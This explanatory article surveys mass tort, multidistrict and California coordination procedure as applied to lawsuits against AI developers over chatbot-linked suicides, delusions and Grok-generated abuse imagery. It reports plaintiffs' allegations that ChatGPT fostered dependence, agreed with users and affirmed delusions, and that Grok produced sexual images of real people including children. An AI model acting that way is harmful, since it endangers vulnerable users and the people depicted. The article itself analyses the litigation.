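# Mass torts and multidistrict litigation over harm caused by AI

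## How similar injury claims are brought together, and where the AI cases stand

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for damages. A mass tort is a large set of separate injury claims over the same product or conduct. Each claim has its own facts and losses, but the claims overlap so much that hearing each one from scratch would waste time. Asbestos, breast implants and opioids led to mass torts in the United States. Since October 2024, when a family sued the chatbot company Character.AI over a death, users and relatives have brought similar claims against AI developers.

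Most of these claims rest on product liability, the part of tort law that deals with harm from defective products. A plaintiff can allege a design defect, meaning that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, often because a safer design was feasible. Or the complaint may be a failure to warn: the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not adequately disclose it. Plaintiffs usually plead both in two versions, strict liability, which looks at the product, and negligence, which looks at whether the maker took reasonable care. (Whether a chatbot is a "product" at all is a contested point.)

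Bringing even one such case is expensive. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, two firms that sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in November 2025, estimated that preparing eight cases for trial would involve terabytes of documents and depositions (sworn interviews before trial) of at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. The estimate comes from the petition that led to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Much of that work concerns OpenAI rather than any particular plaintiff, so a single case would need a good part of it too. American plaintiffs generally pay their own lawyers even when they win, and injury lawyers mostly work for a share of the damages. A firm that would lose money on one case may therefore be able to afford fifty, because it can spread the cost of the shared work across them.

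Courts handle similar injury claims together in three main ways: class actions, federal multidistrict litigation (MDL) and coordinated proceedings within one state's courts.

### Class actions, and why they rarely fit injuries

In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a defined group. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23, the group must be large, its members must share some question of law or fact, and the plaintiffs must have typical claims and protect the other members adequately. Class actions for damages normally use Rule 23(b)(3), which also requires that common questions "predominate" over questions that affect only individual members, and that a class action be "superior" to other available ways of deciding the dispute. Members get notice and may opt out, and the result binds everyone who stays in.

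The Supreme Court made this route very hard for personal injury in two asbestos cases. *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) concerned a proposed settlement between twenty asbestos companies and a class of perhaps millions of people who had been exposed to asbestos. The members had encountered different products, for different lengths of time, and had different diseases or none yet. The Court held that their shared interest in fair compensation was not enough to make common questions predominate over individual ones. Their interests also conflicted, because sick members wanted generous payments at once, while healthy members needed a fund that would still have money decades later.

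In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) the lawyers tried another part of Rule 23, which allows a class with no right to opt out when a "limited fund" cannot pay everyone. The Court rejected that as well, because the parties had largely set the size of the fund by agreement, without proving that no more money was available, and Fibreboard would have kept nearly all of its net worth.

A class of everyone harmed by ChatGPT would face the same obstacle as the class in *Amchem*. The plaintiffs in the first ChatGPT suits include the parents of a boy who died at 16 and a 48-year-old man who alleges a delusional disorder but no suicide attempt. Each user had different conversations with ChatGPT and a different medical history, so a court would have to decide separately whether ChatGPT caused each injury.

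Class actions against AI developers work better where the developer treated every class member the same way. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models for downloading their books from pirate libraries. The class consisted of the owners of works on an identifiable list, and copyright law allows damages without proof of each author's loss. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a newer suit, a proposed class action of 13 October 2026 over OpenAI's collection of children's data. If OpenAI handled every child's data in the same way, one ruling on that practice could resolve most of the case. The individual claims would probably be too small for anyone to sue alone, and Rule 23(b)(3) is best suited to such claims.

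The suits over Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI, raise both common and individual questions. Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026) describes a class action that a plaintiffs' firm filed in March 2026 for three people whose photographs were turned into sexual abuse material. The complaint alleges that xAI knowingly built a generator capable of making sexual images of real people, including children, and refused preventive measures that every other major AI company uses. What xAI built and which safeguards it left out are questions common to the whole class. A class seeking damages would be weakest on the harm to each person, which has to be assessed individually. A judge could still certify a class for certain issues only, or for an order changing the product.

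### How multidistrict litigation works

In an MDL, each plaintiff keeps a separate lawsuit, but one judge manages the shared work. A 1968 federal statute, 28 U.S.C. §1407, authorizes MDLs. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation ("the Panel"), made up of seven federal judges appointed by the Chief Justice, decides whether to create one.

Centralization normally starts when a party to one of the cases petitions the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, though the Panel can also act on its own initiative. Other parties respond, and the Panel hears argument, usually at a session held about every two months. Under the statute, the cases must be pending in different federal districts and share at least one question of fact. Transfer must also serve the convenience of parties and witnesses and promote the "just and efficient conduct" of the cases. If at least four of the Panel's seven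 judges agree, the Panel picks a district and a judge and sends the cases there.

Later cases on the same subject can join as "tag-along" actions, but not automatically. In its *Order Denying Transfer*, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation denied a request by TikTok and its owner ByteDance to add a Kentucky case to the federal social media addiction MDL.

The chosen judge then handles all pretrial work, including the exchange of evidence, motions to dismiss and disputes over experts. The judge may also hold bellwether trials, each of which decides one selected case and helps both sides estimate what the others may be worth. Section 1407 requires the Panel to send any case still unresolved after the pretrial stage back to the district it came from. In *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously held that MDL judges cannot avoid this requirement by transferring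 cases to themselves for trial. Parties can waive the requirement, and many do for bellwether trials. Few cases are sent back, because most end during the pretrial stage.

A small number of MDLs hold most of the cases. According to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026), there were 162 active MDLs with 205,540 pending cases on 3 August 2026, and 21 of those MDLs held 94% of the cases. The MDL over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder alone held a third. The social media MDL had 3,137 cases, and the one over sexual exploitation on the gaming platform Roblox had 177. More than two thirds of MDLs had 100 cases or fewer. An MDL's caseload can also fall to almost nothing. The one over 3M's military earplugs has included 391,225 cases, of which two remain.

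Defendants complain that such numbers put pressure on them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says in *What you need to know about mass tort multidistrict litigation* (2026) that MDLs made up nearly two thirds of private civil cases in federal court in 2024. It also cites an estimate, which it attributes to the federal Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, that 20 to 30 percent of claims in mass tort MDLs, and perhaps up to half, may be marginal or frivolous. The Chamber has an obvious interest in making this criticism, but part of it is hard to dismiss because weak claims also reduce what genuine victims receive.

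Rule 16.1, in force since 1 December 2025, is a mild response to that criticism. It encourages the MDL judge to hold an early management conference and have the parties report on issues including who will lead the plaintiffs' side and how and when both sides will exchange information about the factual basis of their claims and defenses. The rule gives judges wide discretion, so its effect on weak claims will depend on the judge.

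### The ChatGPT cases in California

The largest coordinated group of chatbot injury cases is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP 5431) in California state court. A JCCP is California's counterpart to an MDL.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in San Francisco and Los Angeles on 6 November, and the lawyers who filed them then asked for all eight to go before one judge. All eight concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and injuries in or after April 2025. Five involve deaths. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed the product to make users psychologically dependent on it by storing intimate details in its memory, imitating human empathy, tending to agree with users, and constantly prompting them to keep talking.

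Under section 404.1 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a judge deciding whether to coordinate cases weighs whether common questions predominate and matter to the litigation, how far each case has progressed, the convenience of those involved, the burden on the courts, the risk of inconsistent rulings, and the chance that the cases would settle without coordination. California's appeals courts interpret these factors generously in favor of coordination. In *McGhan Medical v. Superior Court* (1992), one court ordered coordination of some 600 breast implant cases even though the manufacturers, designs and injuries varied. Eight suits over one version of one product easily meet that standard.

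OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in one of four cases added to the list by then. Judge Stephen M. Murphy ruled for the petitioners on 3 February 2026. His Superior Court of California order covers twelve cases: five each from Los Angeles and San Francisco, and one each from Alameda and San Diego. He recommended San Francisco as the site and stayed all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over. The stay blocked motions about evidence and challenges to the complaints, but the parties still had to confer over answers they already owed each other. The Raines, who had sued more than two months before the others, therefore had to wait. The stay also made OpenAI's own pending request for one unnecessary.

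The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that the Judicial Council then ordered the coordination. A coordination judge has more discretion than an MDL judge. The statute provides for one judge to hear the cases "for all purposes", including trial, and no rule like the one in *Lexecon* requires the judge to send them back, though the judge may.

### Why these cases stay in state court

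Defendants in mass torts often prefer federal court and can usually get there. When the plaintiff and defendant come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, the defendant can "remove" a state case to the local federal court. But under the forum-defendant rule, 28 U.S.C. §1441(b)(2), a defendant sued in its home state cannot remove a case on this ground. The idea is that federal courts protect outsiders from local prejudice, and a company at home doesn't need that protection. OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, so if someone from Florida sues it in a California court under state law, the case will ordinarily stay there.

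Plaintiffs from outside California have sued in its state courts. One is a Florida pastor who says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A Canadian mother sued there over a suicide she claims ChatGPT aided (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In October 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy also sued there, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for tapering off her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

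The rule protects the plaintiff's choice only if a home-state defendant has been "properly joined and served", so some companies watch court dockets in order to remove a case before they are served. Federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have allowed this.

Defendants would gain a second way into federal court if the number of plaintiffs grew large enough. Under the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, a defendant can remove a "mass action", in which 100 or more people propose to try their claims for money jointly, and the forum-defendant rule does not apply. Coordination for pretrial work alone doesn't count. But in *Corber v. Xanodyne* (2014) the federal appeals court for California and its neighbors held that plaintiffs who had asked for coordination "for all purposes" had in effect proposed a joint trial. Twelve cases are far below the threshold, but if the proceeding reaches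 100 plaintiffs, their lawyers will have to word their requests for coordination carefully. Removal would not automatically lead to a federal MDL, because the Act bars the transfer of a mass action under §1407 unless a majority of its plaintiffs ask for it.

### The petition for a federal AI proceeding

The Panel can only move cases already in federal court, so it cannot move those in JCCP 5431. Its August 2026 list of MDLs included none for chatbot injuries. The list did include 19 copyright cases against OpenAI and a privacy docket against the face-recognition company Clearview AI, which had no cases left in it.

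On 5 October, Potts Law Firm (2026), a plaintiffs' firm, announced that it had asked the Panel to consolidate "nationwide artificial intelligence litigation". The suits it had publicized until then were much narrower than that phrase suggests. In July it sued xAI on behalf of a family whose child allegedly appears in AI-generated sexual abuse material, a case connected with the prosecution of a photographer from Bentonville, Arkansas. By mid-August it had announced its fourth suit against xAI. The petition therefore probably concerns Grok's images, not the suicides and delusions at issue in California.

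By late November the Panel had published no ruling on Potts. The September session in the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Panel Orders* included new petitions over Apple's AirTags and Amazon's handling of tariffs, but none about AI. The Panel's table of active MDLs by type lists one petition filed on 3 October 2025 and granted on 16 December, and another filed three days later and granted on 5 February. A decision on Potts could similarly come in December or February.

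A petition's chances depend mostly on which defendants it names. According to the law firm Dechert, the Panel granted 21 of the 32 petitions it considered in 2025, including four of the five about product liability. The fifth came from plaintiffs who blamed video games for addiction. They had already failed once, and this time they named only three gaming platforms as defendants. The Panel still expected other companies and products to be "drawn into this litigation", because a player's other games would bear on what had caused the addiction, and it thought the result would be "unwieldy". Two days later it granted the Roblox petition, which concerned one platform and defenses that the cases were likely to share, including Section 230, which protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content.

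The Panel also refused a single MDL against several manufacturers of spinal cord stimulators, and plaintiffs then asked for one against Abbott alone (Mealey's, *JPMDL To Consider Abbott-Only MDL For Spinal Cord Stimulator Injury Cases*, 2026). By then the Panel had already created an MDL for Boston Scientific's devices.

A petition that covers several AI developers would probably fail for the same reason as the video game petition. One limited to xAI and Grok is more like the Roblox petition and has a reasonable chance. The small number of cases may count against it, since the Panel wants stronger reasons when there are only a few, but that doesn't rule out an MDL. Two of the MDLs on the Panel's August list have never had more than two cases.

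A bigger obstacle may be that Grok litigation is already centered in San José. xAI tried to halt a proposed class action there and move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Headlines collected by the law firm Berger Montague show that the attempt had failed by late September and that four firms got the job of leading the litigation in October. The Panel could decide that the lawyers in Arkansas and California can cooperate, or it could send the Arkansas cases to San José.

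### The states' own suits

State governments are suing too. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, and the states share counsel, but they filed separately. Texas became the tenth state to sue on 23 October, with a consumer protection suit in state court, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Mexico has also sued xAI, as The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) reported on 2 December.

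States that coordinate this closely could have filed one joint suit, but each relies on its own consumer law, with its own penalties, and would rather argue before its own judges. Federal law makes it easy for them to stay in state court. A state is not a "citizen" of any state, so a company cannot remove its suit to federal court on the ground that the two sides are citizens of different states. Such a suit is not a mass action either. The Supreme Court held in *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014) that a state suing alone is one plaintiff, even when it seeks money for thousands of residents. The Panel can collect a state's suit along with the others only if the state files in federal court or brings a federal claim that lets the company remove the case.

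### One claimant's options

Suppose a teacher in Kansas spent two weeks in hospital after months of conversations in which ChatGPT's replies confirmed her delusions. She wants compensation from OpenAI.

She could sue in San Francisco Superior Court and ask to join JCCP 5431. The forum-defendant rule would normally keep her case in state court, and she would share the cost of evidence with the other plaintiffs. The judge might apply Kansas law to parts of her claim. She would also need to file within Kansas's two-year limit for injury suits, because California generally bars a claim that has expired where it arose.

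If she instead sued in state court in Kansas, where she lives, OpenAI could remove the case to the federal court there because it is from out of state. No chatbot MDL exists, so she would then litigate more or less alone, with her own experts and document disputes. If the Panel later created one, her case would probably move to the MDL judge for pretrial work and return to Kansas for trial, if it lasted that long. An MDL limited to Grok would not include her case.

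A class action would not cover the hospital stay. If her daughter also used ChatGPT, though, the suit over children's data might include the daughter without either of them doing anything. The Kansas attorney general's case could end in penalties or changes to the product, but it would not decide what OpenAI owes her for her injury.

So her lawyer would most likely file in San Francisco, after checking whether she had agreed to an arbitration clause when she opened her account.

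## How the shared legal questions are decided and test cases tried

The judge overseeing JCCP 5431 will have to decide some questions once for all plaintiffs and leave others for individual trials. The litigation over social media addiction is more than three years ahead and has already produced a verdict, so it is the best guide to how this works. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland has overseen the federal cases, MDL 3047, since October 2022. Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles oversees a coordinated state proceeding with nearly 2,500 plaintiffs, according to Common Dreams. In both, young users and their parents allege that Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok designed their platforms to be addictive. School districts have also sued in both.

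### Organizing the cases

An MDL judge usually starts by appointing lead counsel, a small group of lawyers who do the shared work for all the plaintiffs. They choose which witnesses to question and which arguments to make, and each plaintiff's own lawyer mostly has to accept those choices. Their pay normally comes from a percentage of every plaintiff's recovery. Lexi Hazam of Lieff Cabraser and Previn Warren of Motley Rice are lead counsel in MDL 3047.

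Lead counsel file a master complaint containing the allegations the cases share. Each plaintiff adopts it in a short form, ticking the claims that apply and adding names, dates and injuries. If the judge strikes a claim from the master complaint, every plaintiff who ticked it loses it. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Defendants' Demurrer to Master Complaint and Three Short Form Complaints* (2023), Judge Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims because she did not consider a social media platform legally a product. She let the negligence claims proceed.

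Plaintiffs also fill in a fact sheet, a sworn questionnaire about their use of the product, their medical history and anything else that might explain the injury. A judge can dismiss the case of a plaintiff who doesn't return it. Fact sheets are the main early check on weak claims, though they are better for finding missing answers than doubtful ones.

The companies hand over their documents once, for all cases. Hazam told K-12 Dive that a witness might need to give only one deposition instead of one per case. The Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites plaintiffs' exhibits numbered above 1,000. In one from about 2015, which a teenager suing alone would probably never have found, a Meta employee describes a need to "optimize for" students sneaking a look at their phones in chemistry class.

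### Separating design from content

A court grants a motion to dismiss a claim if the claim would fail even if everything in the complaint were true. The companies relied mainly on Section 230 and the First Amendment.

The plaintiffs responded by challenging the design of the platforms rather than what other users had posted. They had a precedent in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents whose sons had died in a car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The federal appeals court that covers California let the case proceed because Snap could have left out the filter without monitoring or removing anyone's posts.

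Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied this reasoning feature by feature. The Northern District of California's 2026 order lists the results, including these:

| Claims that could proceed | Claims that Section 230 or the First Amendment barred |
| --- | --- |
| No effective time limits for users to switch on | No time limits by default |
| No effective parental controls or notifications | No blocks during school hours or at night |
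| Weak age verification | Recommending minors' accounts to adult strangers |
| Accounts harder to delete than to create | Feeds with no beginning or end |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | Algorithms that promote addictive engagement |

Features in the two columns can be very similar. A default time limit would restrict how much of other people's content a platform shows, while an optional one leaves the choice to the user. But Meta projected that more than 99% of teenage Instagram users would not use its time limit, so the optional kind may do little good. The judge declined, at that stage, to bar the broader claim that the companies had failed to warn of known addiction risks, whichever feature caused them.

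*Federal Multidistrict Litigation and Social Media Addiction* (Calvert, 2025) describes five such rulings between November 2023 and February 2025, which narrowed the federal cases without ending them. Their effects varied among plaintiffs because an MDL judge applies the state law that would have governed each case in the court where it began. School districts had claimed under the laws of nineteen states that the platforms were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. The Northern District of California (2024) dismissed only the nuisance claims brought under the laws of Illinois, New Jersey, Rhode Island and South Carolina.

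Meta tried to appeal immediately, but the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (10 August 2026) that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not immunity from being sued, so Meta has to wait for a final judgment. One trial judge's line between design and content can therefore govern thousands of cases for years. If an appeals court later draws that line differently, it could overturn verdicts that depend on the trial judge's version.

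### How a ruling on experts can end an MDL

Before trial, each side can ask the judge to exclude the other's expert witnesses. In a mass tort, the most important experts testify about general causation, which is whether the product can cause the kind of injury alleged. (Specific causation is whether it caused a particular plaintiff's injury.) Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side presenting an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. All plaintiffs with the same kind of injury share the question of general causation, so if the judge excludes their experts on it, they usually all lose.

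The Zantac MDL concerned a heartburn drug whose active ingredient can break down into a probable carcinogen. In December 2022 Judge Robin Rosenberg in Florida excluded the plaintiffs' general causation experts on all five cancers still at issue and gave judgment to the manufacturers, which ended most of the federal claims. The ruling did not bind state courts, and in 2024 a Delaware judge allowed similar experts in a proceeding with about 75,000 plaintiffs. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025.

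In March 2026, a court excluded the general causation experts for plaintiffs who blamed heavy metals in baby food for autism and attention disorders (Brothers, Drosick and colleagues, 2026, *A Recipe for Exclusion*). The experts had extrapolated from studies of lead and arsenic that did not look specifically at baby food.

The social media plaintiffs did better in the same federal district. Judge Gonzalez Rogers admitted much of their general causation testimony and excluded three opinions by two of the companies' experts, according to the Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). The defense firm Hollingsworth LLP argues in *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) that she let the jury decide questions of reliability that Rule 702 assigns to the judge. The firm points to the companies' argument that the plaintiffs'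 experts relied on research about social media in general and did not tie it to particular features. This concern is fair, because a study of heavy Instagram use can't easily show what better parental controls would have changed.

### Summary judgment and the choice of test cases

At summary judgment, after the parties have gathered their evidence, the judge decides whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. If not, the case does not go to trial.

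The school district of Breathitt County, Kentucky, was the first to face this question of causation in MDL 3047. It claimed $2.2 million to $3.0 million for staff time lost to students' compulsive use of the platforms, and about $65,000 in direct costs. The companies replied that its evidence concerned "social media" as a whole and did not separate the permitted claims from the barred ones. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in February 2026. Under Kentucky law, a company's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm but needn't be the only cause, so a jury could infer the connection from circumstantial evidence. I expect this ruling to be one of the first targets of an appeal.

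The decision formally concerned one district, but the judge marked it as relating to all cases, and the other districts rely on much of the same evidence.

Lawyers for both sides propose bellwether cases, and the judge narrows the list and sets the order. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) counts eleven in MDL 3047: five personal injury cases and six from school districts. Each side has reason to propose its own best cases. The companies asked the judge to exclude the case from the Tucson, Arizona, school district, which the plaintiffs had chosen, but she kept it in.

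### The first Los Angeles verdict

Judge Kuhl also refused summary judgment in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial. The first plaintiff was a 20-year-old Californian known as K.G.M., or Kaley. According to The Washington Times (2026), she testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed the platforms for her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap settled with her shortly before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. Swift and Hughes (2026) reported in *Section 230 plays differently in parallel Calif., New Mexico social media trials* that the judge tried to keep design features and content strictly separate in the evidence.

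On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps and in failing to warn of the dangers. It awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. It added $3 million in punitive damages, which California allows only on clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives the punitive shares as $2.1 million and $900,000, so Meta owes $4.2 million in all and YouTube $1.8 million.

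In June the trial court refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. That left the companies only an appeal. Meta had said after the verdict that it was evaluating its legal options.

The next Los Angeles trial did not get past jury selection because Snap settled with two plaintiffs on 2 November, Law360 reported in *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

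### The school districts' mixed results

School districts' claims depend on whether a social media company owes anything to an organization that bears the cost of other people's addiction. Judge Kuhl held in June 2024 that it does not, writing that the districts were not addicted and that the addiction did not physically injure them (Insurance Journal, 2024). In November 2026 a California appeals court agreed and refused to revive the negligence and nuisance claims of four districts, from California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

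Judge Gonzalez Rogers had taken nearly the opposite view in 2024, and most of the districts' negligence claims are still pending in federal court. All four companies settled Breathitt's case in May 2026, before it reached a jury, for a reported $27 million. The next trial, set for 8 February 2027, involves Tucson and Charleston County, South Carolina. The California appeal ruling does not control Arizona or South Carolina law, but the companies will surely cite it.

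### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability covers products but generally not services, and in California this distinction can affect who bears the burden of proof. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case, the burden stays with the plaintiff.

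The best-known chatbot ruling favors plaintiffs. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product because the claims focused on specific design features, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The judge did not treat the ideas expressed in the conversations as a product. The case settled before any appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

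OpenAI's filings in the California proceeding call ChatGPT a "software based service". Older law gives this some support. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom guide were not a product, even though readers who relied on it became critically ill. But the court also suggested that software might be a product.

The Los Angeles verdict suggests that the plaintiffs could still go to trial even if a court accepted OpenAI's argument, which the National Law Review article calls "dispositive." Judge Kuhl had thrown out the product liability claims in Los Angeles, and K.G.M. still won $6 million for negligence. The plaintiffs would have more to prove, which would help OpenAI.

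Even if ChatGPT is a product, developers can argue that design defect law doesn't suit a language model, because nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming. The plaintiffs can answer that they don't need to, because they object to choices that OpenAI made deliberately, such as storing intimate details in memory. They can also propose alternatives, such as ending a conversation about suicide methods.

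### Section 230 when the company's model wrote the words

Section 230 covers only information provided by "another" party, and under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating information is a provider of it. When ChatGPT composes a reply, it is hard to see who that other party would be. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*.

Developers could argue that they merely supply a neutral tool, because a model learns from other people's writing and responds to the user's own prompt. This argument is most persuasive when a chatbot quotes or closely summarizes a web page. It is much weaker when the chatbot encourages a user's delusion in a reply that no third party wrote.

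### Is the output protected speech?

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's note about social media, argues that if a feature falls outside Section 230 because it is the company's own contribution, the First Amendment should protect it as the company's expression. Courts have not readily accepted this argument. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on algorithmic feeds for children and told social media companies that predictive algorithms are not protected speech.

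A chatbot's output looks more like speech than a feed's ranking does, because it consists of sentences. In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive that output. The judge let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. A developer could raise the argument again later in a case, with more evidence about how people shape a model's replies.

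Suing over design features rather than content worked against social media companies, but it helps only partly with chatbots. Age checks, parental controls and reminders to return are separate from what a chatbot says, but a tendency to agree with the user is part of what it says. A judge who considered the output protected speech might therefore dismiss a claim about that tendency and leave the others.

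### When a user harms someone else

The family of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI in federal court on eight counts. One is negligent entrustment, which normally applies to someone who gives a car or gun to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to misuse it.

Courts generally do not require a company to protect strangers from its customers. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a California appeals court held that Apple owed no duty to a family hit by a driver who was using FaceTime, although Apple had patented a way to lock the feature for people who are driving. OpenAI can also argue that the shooter himself chose to commit the crime.

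The family's best reply is that a chatbot developer may receive warnings that a phone maker never does. If a user describes a planned attack, the developer's servers hold the description. The entrustment claim may depend on whether the company "knows" what only its software has processed, which is a difficult question. Florida law also defines duty fairly broadly, since a duty can arise whenever a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. The California school ruling threatens the family's case less than it may appear to, because the districts had lost money, while the shooting victims suffered physical injury.

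### Proving causation from conversations

Chat logs give these plaintiffs a dated record of the exposure, which Zantac users lacked. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in conversations with him and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. But logs help the defense too. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years.

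Disputes over specific causation will therefore be as much about each person's life as about the transcripts. In Los Angeles, social media companies and the teenagers suing them have already argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence at home, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Similar arguments are likely in almost every chatbot case.

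General causation may be harder to prove, because a transcript of ChatGPT endorsing a delusion doesn't show whether the user would have become ill anyway. Answering that question takes research comparing many users, and experts who borrow from studies of loneliness or social media would invite the objection that defeated the baby food plaintiffs. OpenAI has data that could help. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning. Those figures don't establish what caused the symptoms, but plaintiffs could request the underlying data in discovery and have their experts test whether symptoms worsened with heavier use or after a change of model. OpenAI would have a strong privacy objection, since most of those users are not plaintiffs.

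## How mass claims end: settlement, arbitration and bankruptcy

Nearly all mass tort claims that survive the disputes over experts and summary judgment end in a settlement. A judge can try only a handful of these cases a year. A defendant facing thousands of claims wants to know its total cost, and most plaintiffs would rather take a guaranteed payment than wait years for a verdict they may lose. Lead counsel have often advanced millions of dollars in expenses and earn nothing until the claims pay out, so they have their own reason to settle.

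A class settlement would bind every class member who didn't opt out, but the decisions in *Amchem* and *Ortiz* mostly ruled out such settlements for injury claims. Lawyers instead use a global settlement, a contract that offers payment to all or nearly all claimants. A majority of claimants can't impose it on the rest, because professional rules forbid a lawyer to settle for a group of clients unless each one knows the terms and agrees in writing.

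### How a global settlement divides the money

Bellwether trials show roughly what the claims are worth. If juries side with half the plaintiffs and award the winners $2 million on average, a similar claim is worth about $1 million, minus a discount for delay and the risk of an appeal. Claims with milder injuries or less documentation are worth less.

The parties then agree on a grid that pays more for worse injuries and better proof. A claims administrator, usually a private company, checks each file against it. Suppose a chatbot developer pays $90 million to 480 claimants under this grid, in which every figure is invented:

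| Injury | Strong proof | Partial proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 20 claimants, 100 points each | 20 claimants, 50 points each |
| Hospital stay | 60 claimants, 40 points each | 80 claimants, 20 points each |
| Treatment outside hospital | 100 claimants, 10 points each | 200 claimants, 5 points each |

The points add up to 9,000, so each is worth $10,000. The Kansas teacher who spent two weeks in hospital would get $400,000 if she had full chat logs and medical records. Her lawyer might take a third. Lead counsel's percentage, which goes into a common fund, would be $26,000 at a rate of 6.5% and often comes out of her lawyer's share.

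The developer also wants the right to withdraw from the deal if too many people refuse it, since the people who refuse may have the strongest cases. If it can withdraw when fewer than 95% accept, 25 refusals are enough to let it do so.

If 600 more people join with mild injuries and partial proof, and the developer adds no money, the total rises to 12,000 points, each worth $7,500. A family with a well-documented death then gets $750,000 instead of $1 million.

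### Vioxx

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after research linked it to heart attacks. Analysts predicted that liability could reach $50 billion, and Merck lost its first trial with a $253 million verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Vioxx Lawsuits for $4.85 Billion Without Admitting Fault* (2007). Merck continued to contest the cases individually and, by the count in Courthouse News' *Merck Offers Vioxx Victims $4.9 Billion*, had won 10 of 15 trials when it settled for $4.85 billion. The trials showed Merck how juries valued the injuries and reduced the amount it paid to settle.

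Merck's November 2007 Vioxx settlement set aside $4 billion for heart attack claims and $850 million for stroke claims. It would bind Merck only if 85% of plaintiffs accepted (Associated Press, *Vioxx settlement costs Merck $4.85-billion*, 2007). One private program covered the federal MDL and coordinated proceedings in California, New Jersey and Texas (copy of the agreement at Law Insider). OpenAI could therefore settle with plaintiffs in JCCP 5431 and in federal court together, even without a federal MDL.

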